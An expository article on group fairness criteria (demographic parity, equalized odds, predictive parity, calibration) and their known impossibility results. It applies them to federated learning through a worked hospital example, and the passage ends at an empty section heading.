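# Group fairness and accuracy when data differ across groups and sites

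## Group fairness, base rates and federated learning: the background

Group fairness requires a predictive model to treat demographic groups alike on a chosen statistic, such as the share of applicants the model approves. To check it, one computes the statistic for each group and compares the results. Federated learning lets several organizations or devices train a model together without sharing their data. Both matter when hospitals, banks or phone companies build shared models for decisions about people. They are hard to combine because a fairness statistic describes a whole population, and in federated learning nobody sees the whole population's data at once.

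According to *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, researchers in educational testing worked with fairness criteria similar to those in machine learning as early as the 1960s and 1970s. The best known came from Anne Cleary, who studied bias in the Scholastic Aptitude Test between Black and white college students. A test meets Cleary's criterion if knowing a student's group does not improve a linear prediction of the student's later performance from the test score.

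### A prediction task with two groups

The simplest setting is a yes-or-no prediction. Each person has features $X$ (such as test results or a credit history), an outcome $Y$ that equals 1 or 0, and a group $G$ (such as race, sex or age band), which the literature calls the sensitive attribute. The model uses $X$ to make a prediction $\hat Y$. Many models first compute a score $S$ between 0 and 1, then predict $\hat Y = 1$ if $S$ exceeds a threshold.

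Deleting $G$ from the data does not make a model neutral, because other features predict group membership. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call the approach ineffective for this reason. For example, a visit to any one website is only faintly related to gender, but many visits together predict it fairly well.

Suppose some hospitals want to predict which surgical patients will develop a complication, so that they can offer those patients a place in a follow-up programme. A patient who needs the programme would then want a positive prediction. In lending models, the positive class is often default, so applicants want a negative prediction. Barocas and colleagues warn in *Classification* that this switch often causes confusion, because it swaps false positives and false negatives.

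Crossing the prediction with the outcome gives four cells, together known as the confusion matrix. True positives (TP) have the outcome and the model predicts it; false negatives (FN) have it and the model misses them; false positives (FP) do not have it but the model predicts that they do; true negatives (TN) make up the rest. With $n$ people in all, the basic quantities are

$$\text{accuracy}=P(\hat Y=Y)=\frac{TP+TN}{n},\qquad \text{base rate } p=P(Y=1)=\frac{TP+FN}{n},$$

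$$\text{selection rate}=P(\hat Y=1)=\frac{TP+FP}{n},\qquad \text{TPR}=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1)=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},$$

$$\text{FPR}=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0)=\frac{FP}{FP+TN},\qquad \text{PPV}=P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=1)=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

The base rate is the share of people who have the outcome, and the selection rate is the share whom the model predicts positive. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share predicted positive among people with the outcome, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share predicted positive among people without it. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive predictions that are correct.

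Now take two groups of 1,000 patients each. Half of the patients in group A have complications, and a fifth of those in group B do. The classifier has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and later sections use them again.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False negatives | 100 | 40 |
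| False positives | 100 | 160 |
| True negatives | 400 | 640 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| PPV | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The classifier makes errors at the same rates in A and B, yet the last two rows differ. The reason is that both quantities depend on the base rate as well as on the error rates:

$$\text{selection rate}=\text{TPR}\cdot p+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-p),\qquad \text{PPV}=\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot p}{\text{TPR}\cdot p+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)}.$$

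The selection rate is $0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.5=0.5$ for group A and $0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8=0.32$ for group B. In group B, the true positives (first term) equal the false positives (second term), so half of the positive predictions are wrong.

Accuracy is the same across the groups because the classifier is right about 80% of the people with the outcome and 80% of the people without it, and therefore about 80% of any mixture of the two. In group B, 80% accuracy is easy to reach. A rule that turned away every B patient would reach it by being right about the 800 who have no complication, but would find none of the 200 who do.

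### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Researchers have proposed dozens of group fairness criteria, which *Classification* reduces to three families. Independence requires the score to be statistically independent of the group ($S\perp G$). Separation requires the same among people who share an outcome ($S\perp G\mid Y$), and sufficiency requires the outcome to be independent of the group among people who share a score ($Y\perp G\mid S$). Most experiments measure versions of these criteria that use the yes-or-no prediction instead of the score.

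Independence for a yes-or-no prediction is demographic parity, which some papers call statistical parity:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid G=A)=P(\hat Y=1\mid G=B).$$

People who think all groups have an equal claim to what is on offer, regardless of the recorded outcomes, will want this criterion. The classifier in the example fails it, with a disparity of 18 percentage points. Some authors use a ratio instead of a difference and connect it with the "80 percent rule" from discussions of American discrimination law. Here the ratio is $0.32/0.50=0.64$, so the classifier fails that test too.

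Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. The first is that a hospital could choose its A patients carefully and its B patients at random, and still pass as long as it selected the same share of each group. This can happen without any intent, since a model trained on very few B patients may select among them nearly at random. The second is that a perfect predictor can fail. If the classifier above made no mistakes, it would select 50% of A and 20% of B.

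They proposed two criteria from the separation family in its place. Equal opportunity asks for equal true positive rates,

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,G=A)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,G=B),$$

so that people who need the programme have the same chance of getting in, whichever group they belong to. Equalized odds adds the matching condition for $Y=0$, that is, equal false positive rates, and it suits anyone who wants neither group to bear more than its share of either kind of mistake. The running example satisfies both, and so does any perfect predictor. What these criteria take on trust is the outcome itself. If doctors have under-diagnosed complications in group B for years, then $Y$ is wrong for many B patients, and equal error rates measured against $Y$ are worth little.

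Predictive parity belongs to sufficiency and equalizes PPV:

$$P(Y=1\mid\hat Y=1,G=A)=P(Y=1\mid\hat Y=1,G=B).$$

Its appeal is mostly to whoever has to act on the prediction, because it makes a positive result mean the same thing in every group. In the example it does not. A nurse who sees an A patient on the list can expect the model to be right four times in five, and for a B patient the nurse might as well toss a coin. (Full sufficiency for a yes-or-no prediction also requires negative predictions to be equally reliable. Here they are correct for 80% of the A patients whom the model turns down and about 94% of the B patients.)

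Calibration within groups is the corresponding demand on scores:

$$P(Y=1\mid S=s,G=g)=s\quad\text{for every score } s \text{ and group } g.$$

Calibration lets a doctor read a score of 0.3 as a 30% risk for patients of either group. The 30% is a frequency among everyone with that score, not a fact about one patient. Ordinary training often produces calibrated scores. Barocas and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard model, to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida, and found its scores close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes.

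A calibrated score can still lead to decisions that fail predictive parity. Suppose the hospitals' model gives every A patient a score of 0.8 or 0.2 and every B patient a score of 0.5 or about 0.06. If these scores match the true frequencies, the model is calibrated in both groups. A single threshold of 0.4 then produces the classifier in the table, with PPVs of 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B.

For a yes-or-no prediction, all of these tests need only the eight counts in the middle of the table, four for each group, so an auditor can easily apply them even when the model is secret. But they don't show how a disparity arose, because spiteful decisions and an underlying difference in health could produce the same eight counts. Some of the criteria also conflict when base rates differ, so a model can't always satisfy all of them.

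### One round of FedAvg

So far the records of all 2,000 patients have been in one table, but in federated learning they are split across several participants. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term and the standard algorithm, FedAvg, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, and called each participant a client and the coordinating computer the server. The server holds the current model, a long list of parameters $w_t$. One round of training goes as follows.

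1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ splits its own $n_k$ records into small batches. For every batch $b$ it nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the prediction error, $w\leftarrow w-\eta\nabla\ell(w;b)$, where $\ell$ is the loss (a measure of error) and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. It may go through its data several times.
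3. The client sends the resulting parameters $w^k_{t+1}$ back. The records stay where they are.
4. The server averages what it receives, giving each client a weight in proportion to its data. If all clients take part and hold $n$ records between them,

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\,w^k_{t+1}.$$

Suppose one hospital has 9,000 records and another has 1,000, and that after local training a parameter is 2.0 at the first and 1.0 at the second. Weighting each hospital by its number of records gives a new shared value of $0.9\times2.0+0.1\times1.0=1.9$. Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026) point out in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* that the large hospital has another advantage besides its greater weight. With batches of a fixed size, it takes nine times as many local steps per pass through its data, so its copy of the model can move further towards what suits its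 own patients.

To test whether averaging parameters works, McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged them. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg gives every client the same starting point in each round. Letting clients train more between exchanges cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending an update after every step.

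FedAvg minimizes the average loss over all records, $\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}F_k(w)$, where $F_k$ is the average loss at client $k$. This objective does not include the group $G$, and a small group on which the model performs poorly barely changes the total. According to *FairFed* (2021), which proposed one of the earlier federated fairness methods, the result can be a high-performing global model that discriminates against that group. Centralized training has the same problem, but a central developer can look up everyone's group and correct the model. A federated server normally sees neither the records nor the sensitive attributes in them, and Salazar, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, count this restriction among the main obstacles in the field.

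### How clients' data differ

If each client held a random sample of the pooled population, its data would be independent and identically distributed (IID), and federated training would differ little from ordinary training. Real clients' data distributions differ, which is called data heterogeneity. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey, gives the usual classification of these differences. For group fairness, it helps to treat differences in group mix as a separate category. Below, $P_k$ is the distribution of the data at client $k$.

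The group mix, $P_k(G)$, differs across clients when they serve different populations. *Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Hamman and Dutta, 2023) gives the example of a bank whose customers are primarily of one race.

Base rates, $P_k(Y)$, differ when the outcome is more common in some places than in others. The survey calls this label distribution skew and gives the example of an image classifier whose users see kangaroos only in Australia or at the zoo. *Modular Federated Learning* (Vicente et al., 2025) describes two identical security cameras watching gardens in different countries, where one camera will probably never have a cactus in view. Similarly, a hospital that takes the difficult referrals will see more complications than its neighbours.

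These two kinds are easy to confuse in data. In the running example, one hospital might treat 900 A patients and 100 B patients, while another treats 100 A patients and 900 B patients. Patients of the same group are equally likely to have complications at both hospitals, but the overall base rates are 47% and 23% because the mix of groups differs. A researcher who looked only at the overall rates might conclude that the first hospital had sicker patients or worse surgeons.

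Features differ when the same kind of case looks different from one client to the next. People write the same words with different slants and stroke widths, and photographs of parked cars show snow only in some parts of a country. Different scanners also produce different-looking medical images.

The link between features and outcome, $P_k(Y\mid X)$, differs across clients when the same input has different correct answers. For example, the next word a phone keyboard should suggest after a given phrase depends on the person and the region. Two hospitals that record complications under different rules would also give different labels to identical patients. This kind of difference is the hardest for a shared model to handle because no single rule can be right for every client, whereas one could in principle be right if only the features varied. Some tailoring to each client may therefore be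 essential.

Clients also differ in how much data they have, and FedAvg gives more weight to clients with more data. Real datasets probably combine all of these differences. According to the 2019 survey, however, most artificial test sets varied only the mix of labels across clients, by dividing an existing dataset by class.

### Global and local fairness

With several clients there are two populations on which to measure a disparity. For demographic parity, the global disparity pools everyone and the local disparity looks inside client $k$:

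$$\Delta_{\text{global}}=\bigl|P(\hat Y=1\mid G=A)-P(\hat Y=1\mid G=B)\bigr|,$$

$$\Delta_k=\bigl|P(\hat Y=1\mid G=A,K=k)-P(\hat Y=1\mid G=B,K=k)\bigr|.$$

Conditioning every term on $Y=1$ gives the versions for equal opportunity, and equalized odds also requires the versions conditioned on $Y=0$. A model is globally fair if $\Delta_{\text{global}}$ is below some tolerance, and locally fair if $\Delta_k$ is below a tolerance at every client. The two agree when the clients' data are IID but can differ otherwise.

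Fairness matters both across all sites together and at each site. A regulator watching a consortium of banks may want to know whether the shared model disadvantages a racial group across the whole market. A hospital is responsible for what happens to its own patients. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), who present *FedFACT*, a method for controlling both kinds of disparity together, cite local deployment and legal requirements as reasons to check fairness at each hospital.

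Definitions vary slightly between papers, so the same classifier can get different numbers. Zhang and colleagues compare each group with the whole population instead of with another group, which extends easily to more than two groups. In the running example, the overall selection rate is 41%, and each group is 9 points away from it by their measure, while the two-group formula gives a gap of 18 points.

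In practice, measuring local disparity also requires enough people from both groups at each client. $\Delta_k$ is undefined at a hospital with no B patients, and the measure hardly applies to a phone with one owner. A hospital with 20 B patients who had complications can estimate their true positive rate only roughly. If the true value is 0.8, the standard error is about 9 percentage points.

Much research on federated learning uses the word "fairness" to mean something other than group fairness. Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness*, list several other meanings, including fair selection of clients for training, rewards in proportion to contribution, and similar performance across clients. Salazar and colleagues collected 213 articles on federated fairness, of which only 47 dealt with demographic groups.

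In federated learning, the meaning of fairness most likely to mislead a reader is even performance across clients, because, like group fairness, it compares error between populations. One form, loss parity, requires the model's loss to be about the same at every client. Erraji and colleagues object that some clients have noisier data. If the best loss that any model could reach is 0.6 at one hospital and 0.2 at another, exact parity means raising the second hospital's loss to at least 0.6, which makes the model worse there (levelling down). They prefer to equalize the gap between the shared model's loss and the best loss each client could achieve on its own data. Losses of 0.65 and 0.25 would then count as fair, because both gaps are 0.05.

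Neither version protects demographic groups. If any number of hospitals use the classifier from the running example and its error rates stay the same, it will be 80% accurate at each one, whatever the mix of A and B patients. Performance is then equal across clients, but every hospital that treats both groups selects 50% of its A patients and 32% of its B patients. From here on, fairness means group fairness unless otherwise stated.

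### Where a correction can act

Methods for reducing a disparity fall into three classes, based on when they intervene. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by resampling so that a scarce group appears more often. In-processing changes how the model is trained, usually by adding a fairness penalty or constraint to the loss. Post-processing changes the decisions made from the trained model without changing the model itself, typically by setting a different score threshold for each group. Such a rule is attribute-aware because it takes a person's group as an input.

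Most federated fairness methods use in-processing. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025), which proposes a post-processing method, cites five earlier in-processing methods, one pre-processing method and one post-processing method. Methods from the centralized literature do not carry over directly, because they assume access to the full dataset. A hospital that applies one to its own records can reduce only its local disparity.

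## Which fairness definitions conflict when base rates differ

Changing a model to meet one fairness criterion can make it fail another. Sometimes a better model would meet both, but some conflicts follow from arithmetic. In each group, the selection rate, error rates and predictive values all come from the same four counts: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. The base rate, which is the share of the group that has the outcome, limits what those counts can be. If two groups have different base rates, some of the other statistics must differ too.

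*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the conflict between fairness definitions to the 1960s and 1970s, when Thorndike, Cole and others proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that they cannot all hold at once. The machine learning results date from 2016 and 2017, after a public dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending.

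Below, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the base rates of the two groups, and $q_A$ and $q_B$ are their selection rates. The base rates differ, and neither is 0 or 1.

### Demographic parity against equalized odds

A group's selection rate is $q=p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}$. Under equalized odds, both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, so subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

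$$q_A-q_B=(p_A-p_B)(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}).$$

In the running example, this is $0.3\times0.6=0.18$, the 18-point disparity between selection rates of 50% and 32%.

Demographic parity requires the model to select patients at the same rate in each group. If the model also satisfies equalized odds and the base rates differ, its true positive rate must equal its false positive rate, so it selects patients who will stay well at the same rate as patients who will have a complication. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) conclude in *Fairness Metrics* that the two criteria are mathematically compatible, but not in any way that would help a user.

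*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of such a model. A bank has 6,000 mortgage applicants with long careers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 young applicants, a tenth of whom would. In both groups, the bank's classifier picks 30% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would not, so it satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds. But among the applicants it picks, a third of those with long careers and a tenth of the young ones would repay, the same shares the bank would expect from picking at random within each group.

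The equation also shows that a more informative model has a larger gap in selection rates. $\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$ is 0 for a lottery and 1 for a perfect predictor. If the hospitals improved their model to a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 in both groups, the gap would grow from 18 points to 24. With perfect prediction, it would reach 30 points, the whole difference in base rates.

### Equalized odds against predictive parity

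The ratio $\text{PPV}/(1-\text{PPV})$ is the number of true positives divided by the number of false positives. Per person in the group, there are $p\cdot\text{TPR}$ true positives and $(1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}$ false positives. Setting the ratios equal and solving for FPR gives an identity that Chouldechova (2017) derived in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot\text{TPR}.$$

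In the running example, the right side is $1\times0.25\times0.8=0.2$ for group A and $0.25\times1\times0.8=0.2$ for group B. The base-rate factor is four times as large for A as for B, but the difference in PPV (0.8 against 0.5) exactly offsets this.

Now suppose the hospitals want both groups to have the same PPV and the same TPR. Only the factor $p/(1-p)$ still differs, so the FPR has to be four times as high in A as in B. For example, with a TPR of 0.8 and a PPV of 0.8, the FPR would be 0.2 in A and 0.05 in B, so equalized odds would fail.

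Smola and Smola state two exceptions for a yes-or-no decision. If the model makes no false positives, the FPR is 0 and the PPV is 1 in both groups, whatever the base rates. If it makes no true positives, the PPV is 0 in both, which is of no interest. A model can make no false positives and still miss many cases, so the first exception is broader than perfect prediction, which is how Garg and colleagues describe it. For example, if a model selects only the 40% of complications with unmistakable early signs, its TPR is 0.4, its FPR is 0 and its PPV is 1 for both A and B.

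Even this model fails sufficiency, which covers negative predictions as well as positive ones. It gives negative predictions to 800 A patients, of whom 300 go on to have complications (about 38%), and to 920 B patients, of whom 120 do (13%). A negative prediction is therefore much less reassuring for an A patient.

### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Chouldechova's identity applies to decisions, and one might hope to escape the conflict by giving doctors a score and letting them decide. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that scores have the same problem. They considered three conditions:

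- Calibration within groups, as defined earlier.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

The balance conditions extend equalized odds to scores. If scores can only be 0 or 1, the average score of people with the outcome is the TPR, and the average score of people without it is the FPR. For other scores, balance is weaker than separation because it compares only average scores, not their full distributions.

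By the theorem, a score can satisfy all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or the features allow perfect prediction. The proof needs only averages. Take 100 people with a score of 0.3. Their scores add up to 30, and by calibration 30 of them have the outcome. The same holds at every other score, so the average score in a group equals the group's base rate. Write $x$ for the average score of people without the outcome and $y$ for the average score of people with it. The group's average is a mixture of the two, which gives

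$$(1-p)\,x+p\,y=p.$$

The balance conditions require $x$ and $y$ to be the same in both groups, so one pair of numbers must solve the equation for both base rates. For the hospitals, the equation becomes

$$x+y=1\ \text{ in group A},\qquad 4x+y=1\ \text{ in group B}.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $3x=0$, so $x=0$ and $y=1$. Any other pair of unequal base rates gives the same solution. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so these averages are possible only if everyone without the outcome has a score of 0 and everyone with it has a score of 1, which means the score predicts the outcome perfectly.

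If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same, so the score no longer has to be perfect. Giving every patient the base rate as a score then satisfies all three conditions, though a doctor can't use that score to tell which patients are at higher risk. More informative scores may satisfy the conditions too.

The calibrated score from the running example shows the conflict. It gives A patients 0.8 or 0.2 and B patients 0.5 or about 0.06. Among patients who have complications, the average score is 0.68 in group A and 0.41 in group B. Among patients who do not, it is 0.32 in A and 0.15 in B. B patients who will have complications are therefore rated as much lower risk, on average, than A patients who will, even though each score matches the actual complication rate among the patients in that group who receive it.

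More data would not remove the conflict, because the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues holds even when whoever designs the score already knows the true outcome rate for every combination of features. They place no limit on how the score is computed, so the theorem covers scores that people assign by judgement as well as scores from an algorithm. When base rates differ, the conditions can all be met only if prediction is perfect, which requires the features to determine the outcome. This is rare in medicine or lending. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which nearly satisfying the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

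### Demographic parity against sufficiency

The proof above also implies that independence and calibration within groups are incompatible when base rates differ. A calibrated score averages 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B, so it cannot have the same distribution in both groups, which independence requires.

A similar argument applies to yes-or-no decisions. Let FOR, the false omission rate, be the share of people with the outcome among those whom the model turns down. Everyone with the outcome is either selected or turned down, so

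$$p=q\cdot\text{PPV}+(1-q)\cdot\text{FOR}.$$

In the running example, this gives $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2=0.5$ for group A and $0.32\times0.5+0.68\times0.059=0.2$ for group B. Demographic parity equalizes $q$ and sufficiency equalizes PPV and FOR, so if both hold, the base rates must be equal.

This conflict has no exceptions. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) makes an exception for predictions that are independent of the outcome, but the equation does not allow it. If the hospitals chose patients by lottery, half of the selected A patients and a fifth of the selected B patients would have complications, so the PPVs would differ. A perfect predictor does not avoid the conflict either, because its selection rates equal the base rates and so differ between the groups. It does equalize error rates and predictive values. As a useful, though weak, check on any proposed fairness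 measure, *The impossibility of “fairness”* (2017) recommends asking whether a perfect predictor would satisfy it.

A calibrated score can produce equal selection rates at one threshold even when base rates differ. Garg and colleagues construct such a case with two groups of 100 loan applicants each. In the first group, 40 people have a score of 0.4, 20 have 0.5 and 40 have 0.75. In the second, the numbers are 40, 40 and 20. The scores are calibrated, so the base rates are 56% and 51%. With a threshold of 0.49, the lender selects 60 people from each group, which satisfies demographic parity. With a threshold of 0.55, it selects 40 from the first group and 20 from the second. Independence requires equal selection rates at every threshold, and a calibrated score can't achieve that when base rates differ.

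### One identity behind all three conflicts

Smola and Smola obtain the conflicts between independence, separation and sufficiency from a single identity. For a yes-or-no prediction, it splits the gap in selection rates into three parts:

$$q_A-q_B=p_A(\text{TPR}_A-\text{TPR}_B)+(1-p_A)(\text{FPR}_A-\text{FPR}_B)+(p_A-p_B)(\text{TPR}_B-\text{FPR}_B).$$

To check it, write each selection rate as $p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}$ and collect terms. Under equalized odds, the first two parts vanish and the earlier formula returns. For scores, they replace the rates with whole distributions:

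$$\delta=(p_A-p_B)\,\omega+(1-p_A)\,\delta_0+p_A\,\delta_1.$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the score distributions of groups A and B. $\delta_1$ is the same difference among people who have the outcome, and $\delta_0$ is the difference among people who do not. Within group B, $\omega$ is the difference between the score distributions of people with and without the outcome. It is called the predictive signal because a score unrelated to the outcome has $\omega=0$.

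Independence means $\delta=0$ and separation means $\delta_1=\delta_0=0$. If both hold, then $(p_A-p_B)\,\omega=0$. Since the base rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ differ, the predictive signal $\omega$ must be zero, which makes the score useless for prediction.

Sufficiency comes in through averages. Replace each score $s$ with $f(s)$, the share of people with that score who have the outcome. Under sufficiency, this share is the same in both groups, and the average of $f$ in each group equals its base rate. The left side of the identity, now a difference between averages, is therefore $p_A-p_B$. Independence would make it zero, which is a contradiction. Separation makes the terms with $\delta_1$ and $\delta_0$ vanish instead, leaving

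$$p_A-p_B=(p_A-p_B)\bigl(\text{average } f \text{ with the outcome}-\text{average } f \text{ without it}\bigr).$$

The difference in brackets must be 1. Since $f$ lies between 0 and 1, it has to be 1 for everyone with the outcome and 0 for everyone else, so the score predicts perfectly.

Barocas and colleagues had proved in *Classification* that separation and sufficiency conflict, but under an assumption that ruled out perfect scores. Smola and Smola's argument shows that perfect scores are the only exception. It also covers a stronger 2024 theorem by Stewart and colleagues, which keeps the balance conditions but weakens calibration to require only that the average score differ from the base rate by the same amount in both groups.

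### Which pairs can hold together

Several less demanding pairs are compatible. They all follow from the fact that there are two ways to compute the share of a group who are true positives:

$$q\cdot\text{PPV}=p\cdot\text{TPR}.$$

When $p$ differs between the groups, their selection rates, TPRs and PPVs cannot all be equal, as Garg and colleagues show, unless the model finds no true positives. Any two of these measures can match across groups if the third is free to vary. The table lists these pairs along with the conflicts above.

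| Criteria | Possible with a useful model? | What different base rates require |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | No | TPR equal to FPR, as in a lottery |
| Equalized odds and predictive parity | Only without false positives | PPV of 1 in both groups |
| Separation and sufficiency | Only with perfect prediction | A score that determines the outcome |
| Demographic parity and sufficiency | No | Impossible even for a useless model |
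| Demographic parity and equal opportunity | Yes | A higher FPR in the group with the lower base rate |
| Equal opportunity and predictive parity | Yes | FPRs in proportion to $p/(1-p)$ |
| Demographic parity and predictive parity (equal PPV alone) | Yes | TPRs in inverse proportion to the base rates |
| Calibration within groups and demographic parity at one threshold | Yes | Suitable score distributions, and a threshold that fits them |

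Take demographic parity and equal opportunity. Suppose the hospitals leave group A as it is, with a selection rate of 50% and a TPR of 0.8. In group B, they must also select 500 of 1,000 patients and find 160 of the 200 who will have complications. The other 340 places go to B patients who will have none, so

$$\text{FPR}_B=\frac{340}{800}=0.425,\qquad \text{PPV}_B=\frac{160}{500}=0.32.$$

| | Group A | Group B |
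|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False negatives | 100 | 40 |
| False positives | 100 | 340 |
| True negatives | 400 | 460 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| FPR | 0.2 | 0.425 |

The hospitals can produce these numbers with the model they already have. They use it for 625 of the B patients, picked at random, which fills 200 places. They admit four in five of the remaining 375 by lottery, which fills another 300. On average, the lottery, like the model, admits 80% of the patients who have complications, so the TPR stays at 0.8 while the FPR rises.

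Adding equal opportunity does not prevent the careless selection in one group that Hardt and colleagues objected to. A more detailed score that separated patients with and without complications equally well in both groups would not prevent it either. The same combinations of TPR and FPR would then be available in A and B, so if the hospitals accepted a higher FPR in B for the same TPR, they would always be using the score less well than they could.

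Demographic parity and predictive parity can hold together when base rates differ, but the TPRs will then be unequal. If the hospitals select 250 patients from each group, and 160 of each 250 have complications, both the selection rates (25%) and the PPVs (0.64) are equal. But the programme then reaches 80% of the B patients who need it and only 32% of the A patients who do. Garg and colleagues point out that this pair is of limited use when base rates are far apart, because it forces a low TPR on the group with the higher base rate. Here A's TPR cannot exceed 0.4, even if the model finds every complication in B.

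In the earlier calculation, satisfying both equal opportunity and predictive parity gave false positive rates of 0.2 in group A and 0.05 in group B. A hospital would have to decide whether it is acceptable for patients without the condition to receive unnecessary follow-up four times as often in A as in B.

Two fairness definitions can be mathematically compatible even when a given model cannot satisfy both. The highest score that the hospitals' model gives a B patient is 0.5, so no selection of B patients based on it can have a PPV above 0.5. Half of all A patients have complications, so any selection of A patients that is better than random has a PPV above 0.5. With this score, the hospitals could reach predictive parity only by selecting A patients no better than at random. To avoid this, they would need a model that can identify some B patients whose risk is well above 50%.

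Defrance and De Bie (2023) examined larger combinations in *Maximal Fairness*, using seven criteria that each equalize a single statistic: the selection rate, the TPR, the FPR, the PPV, the false omission rate, accuracy, and the ratio of false negatives to false positives. They found that every pair of criteria can be satisfied together, but only five of the 35 sets of three can be, and no set of four can be.

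These totals depend on their definition of "possible", which requires that each group's counts can still vary over a range of values, for a range of base rates. By this definition, equal selection rates, TPRs and FPRs count as possible, although they force TPR to equal FPR. Two more of the five sets contain a criterion that follows from the other two. For example, equal TPRs and equal PPVs already fix the ratio of false negatives to false positives. The running example satisfies one of the remaining sets, equal TPRs, FPRs and accuracy, because its TPR of 0.8 equals $1-\text{FPR}$.

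The definition also excludes some combinations that a useful model can satisfy. Defrance and De Bie list demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal accuracy as impossible, because together they fix the TPR at exactly one half. But a model could satisfy all three with that TPR. If the hospitals selected 400 of the 1,000 patients in each group and found half of each group's complications, they would be right about 600 patients in each group.

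### No finite checklist certifies fairness

An auditor can avoid these conflicts by choosing criteria that the model can satisfy together. Smola and Smola prove that satisfying all of them never rules out a difference that some further criterion would detect. They call this the Pokémon theorem, after the slogan "gotta catch 'em all". Unlike the earlier results, it applies even when base rates are equal.

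The theorem concerns criteria that compare an average between the groups. Each criterion has a test function $c$ of the features and holds if

$$E[c(X)\mid G=A]=E[c(X)\mid G=B].$$

For demographic parity, $c(x)$ is 1 if the model selects a person with features $x$ and 0 otherwise. If the features have different distributions in the two groups, then even when finitely many such criteria hold, another criterion of the same kind fails.

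Suppose age is the only feature. Every patient in group A is 50, while half of the patients in group B are 30 and the other half are 70. A criterion that compares average ages is met, but one that compares the share of patients over 65 is not, because that share is zero in A and one half in B. Even if an auditor used both criteria, other pairs of populations could meet both and still differ in age distribution.

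Such populations exist for a list of any length. Given $m$ criteria, we can divide the possible feature values into $m+2$ regions, start with two identical groups, and then raise the share of B patients in some regions and lower it in others. These $m+2$ changes must satisfy $m+1$ equations, one for each criterion to keep its value the same and one to keep the shares adding up to one. A system with more unknowns than equations of this kind always has a solution in which some changes are not zero. If the changes are small enough, no share becomes negative, and group B then differs from group A even though all $m$ criteria have the same values for both groups.

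Smola and Smola represent the difference between the groups' distributions as a vector $\delta$ in an infinite-dimensional space. Each criterion corresponds to a direction in this space and holds when that direction is perpendicular to $\delta$. Even if every criterion on the list holds, the criterion that points along $\delta$ fails. The groups differ, so $\delta$ has nonzero length and cannot be perpendicular to itself.

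The same argument applies to error rates if we compare people who share an outcome, and to calibration if we consider the features and outcomes together. Some infinite lists of requirements give stronger guarantees. Equal selection rates at every threshold guarantee that the score satisfies independence, and equal error rates at every threshold guarantee separation. But independence and separation conflict when base rates differ, so only a score that is useless for predicting the outcome can meet both lists.

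How much this should worry an auditor depends on the definition of "fair." The theorem requires the two groups' data to have the same distribution in every respect, which few institutions need. The criterion that fails might concern a feature with no bearing on the decision, and Smola and Smola agree that whether a difference matters depends on the application. Short lists of criteria can also suffice for narrower questions. If the features take only $d$ possible values, $d-1$ well-chosen criteria are enough to establish that the distributions are equal. A hospital that cares only about the selection and error rates of one yes-or-no decision can check those directly.

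They also measured how quickly the difference between the groups shrinks as criteria are added. On three datasets, they chose criteria along the directions in which the pooled data varied most, without looking at how the groups differed. Reducing the squared difference between the groups to 10% of its original size took 2 criteria on court records, 12 on the Adult income dataset and 30 on census data from California. A single criterion built from the measured difference between the groups reduced it to about 4% or less on each dataset.

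## How far the conflicts can be softened, and how to choose

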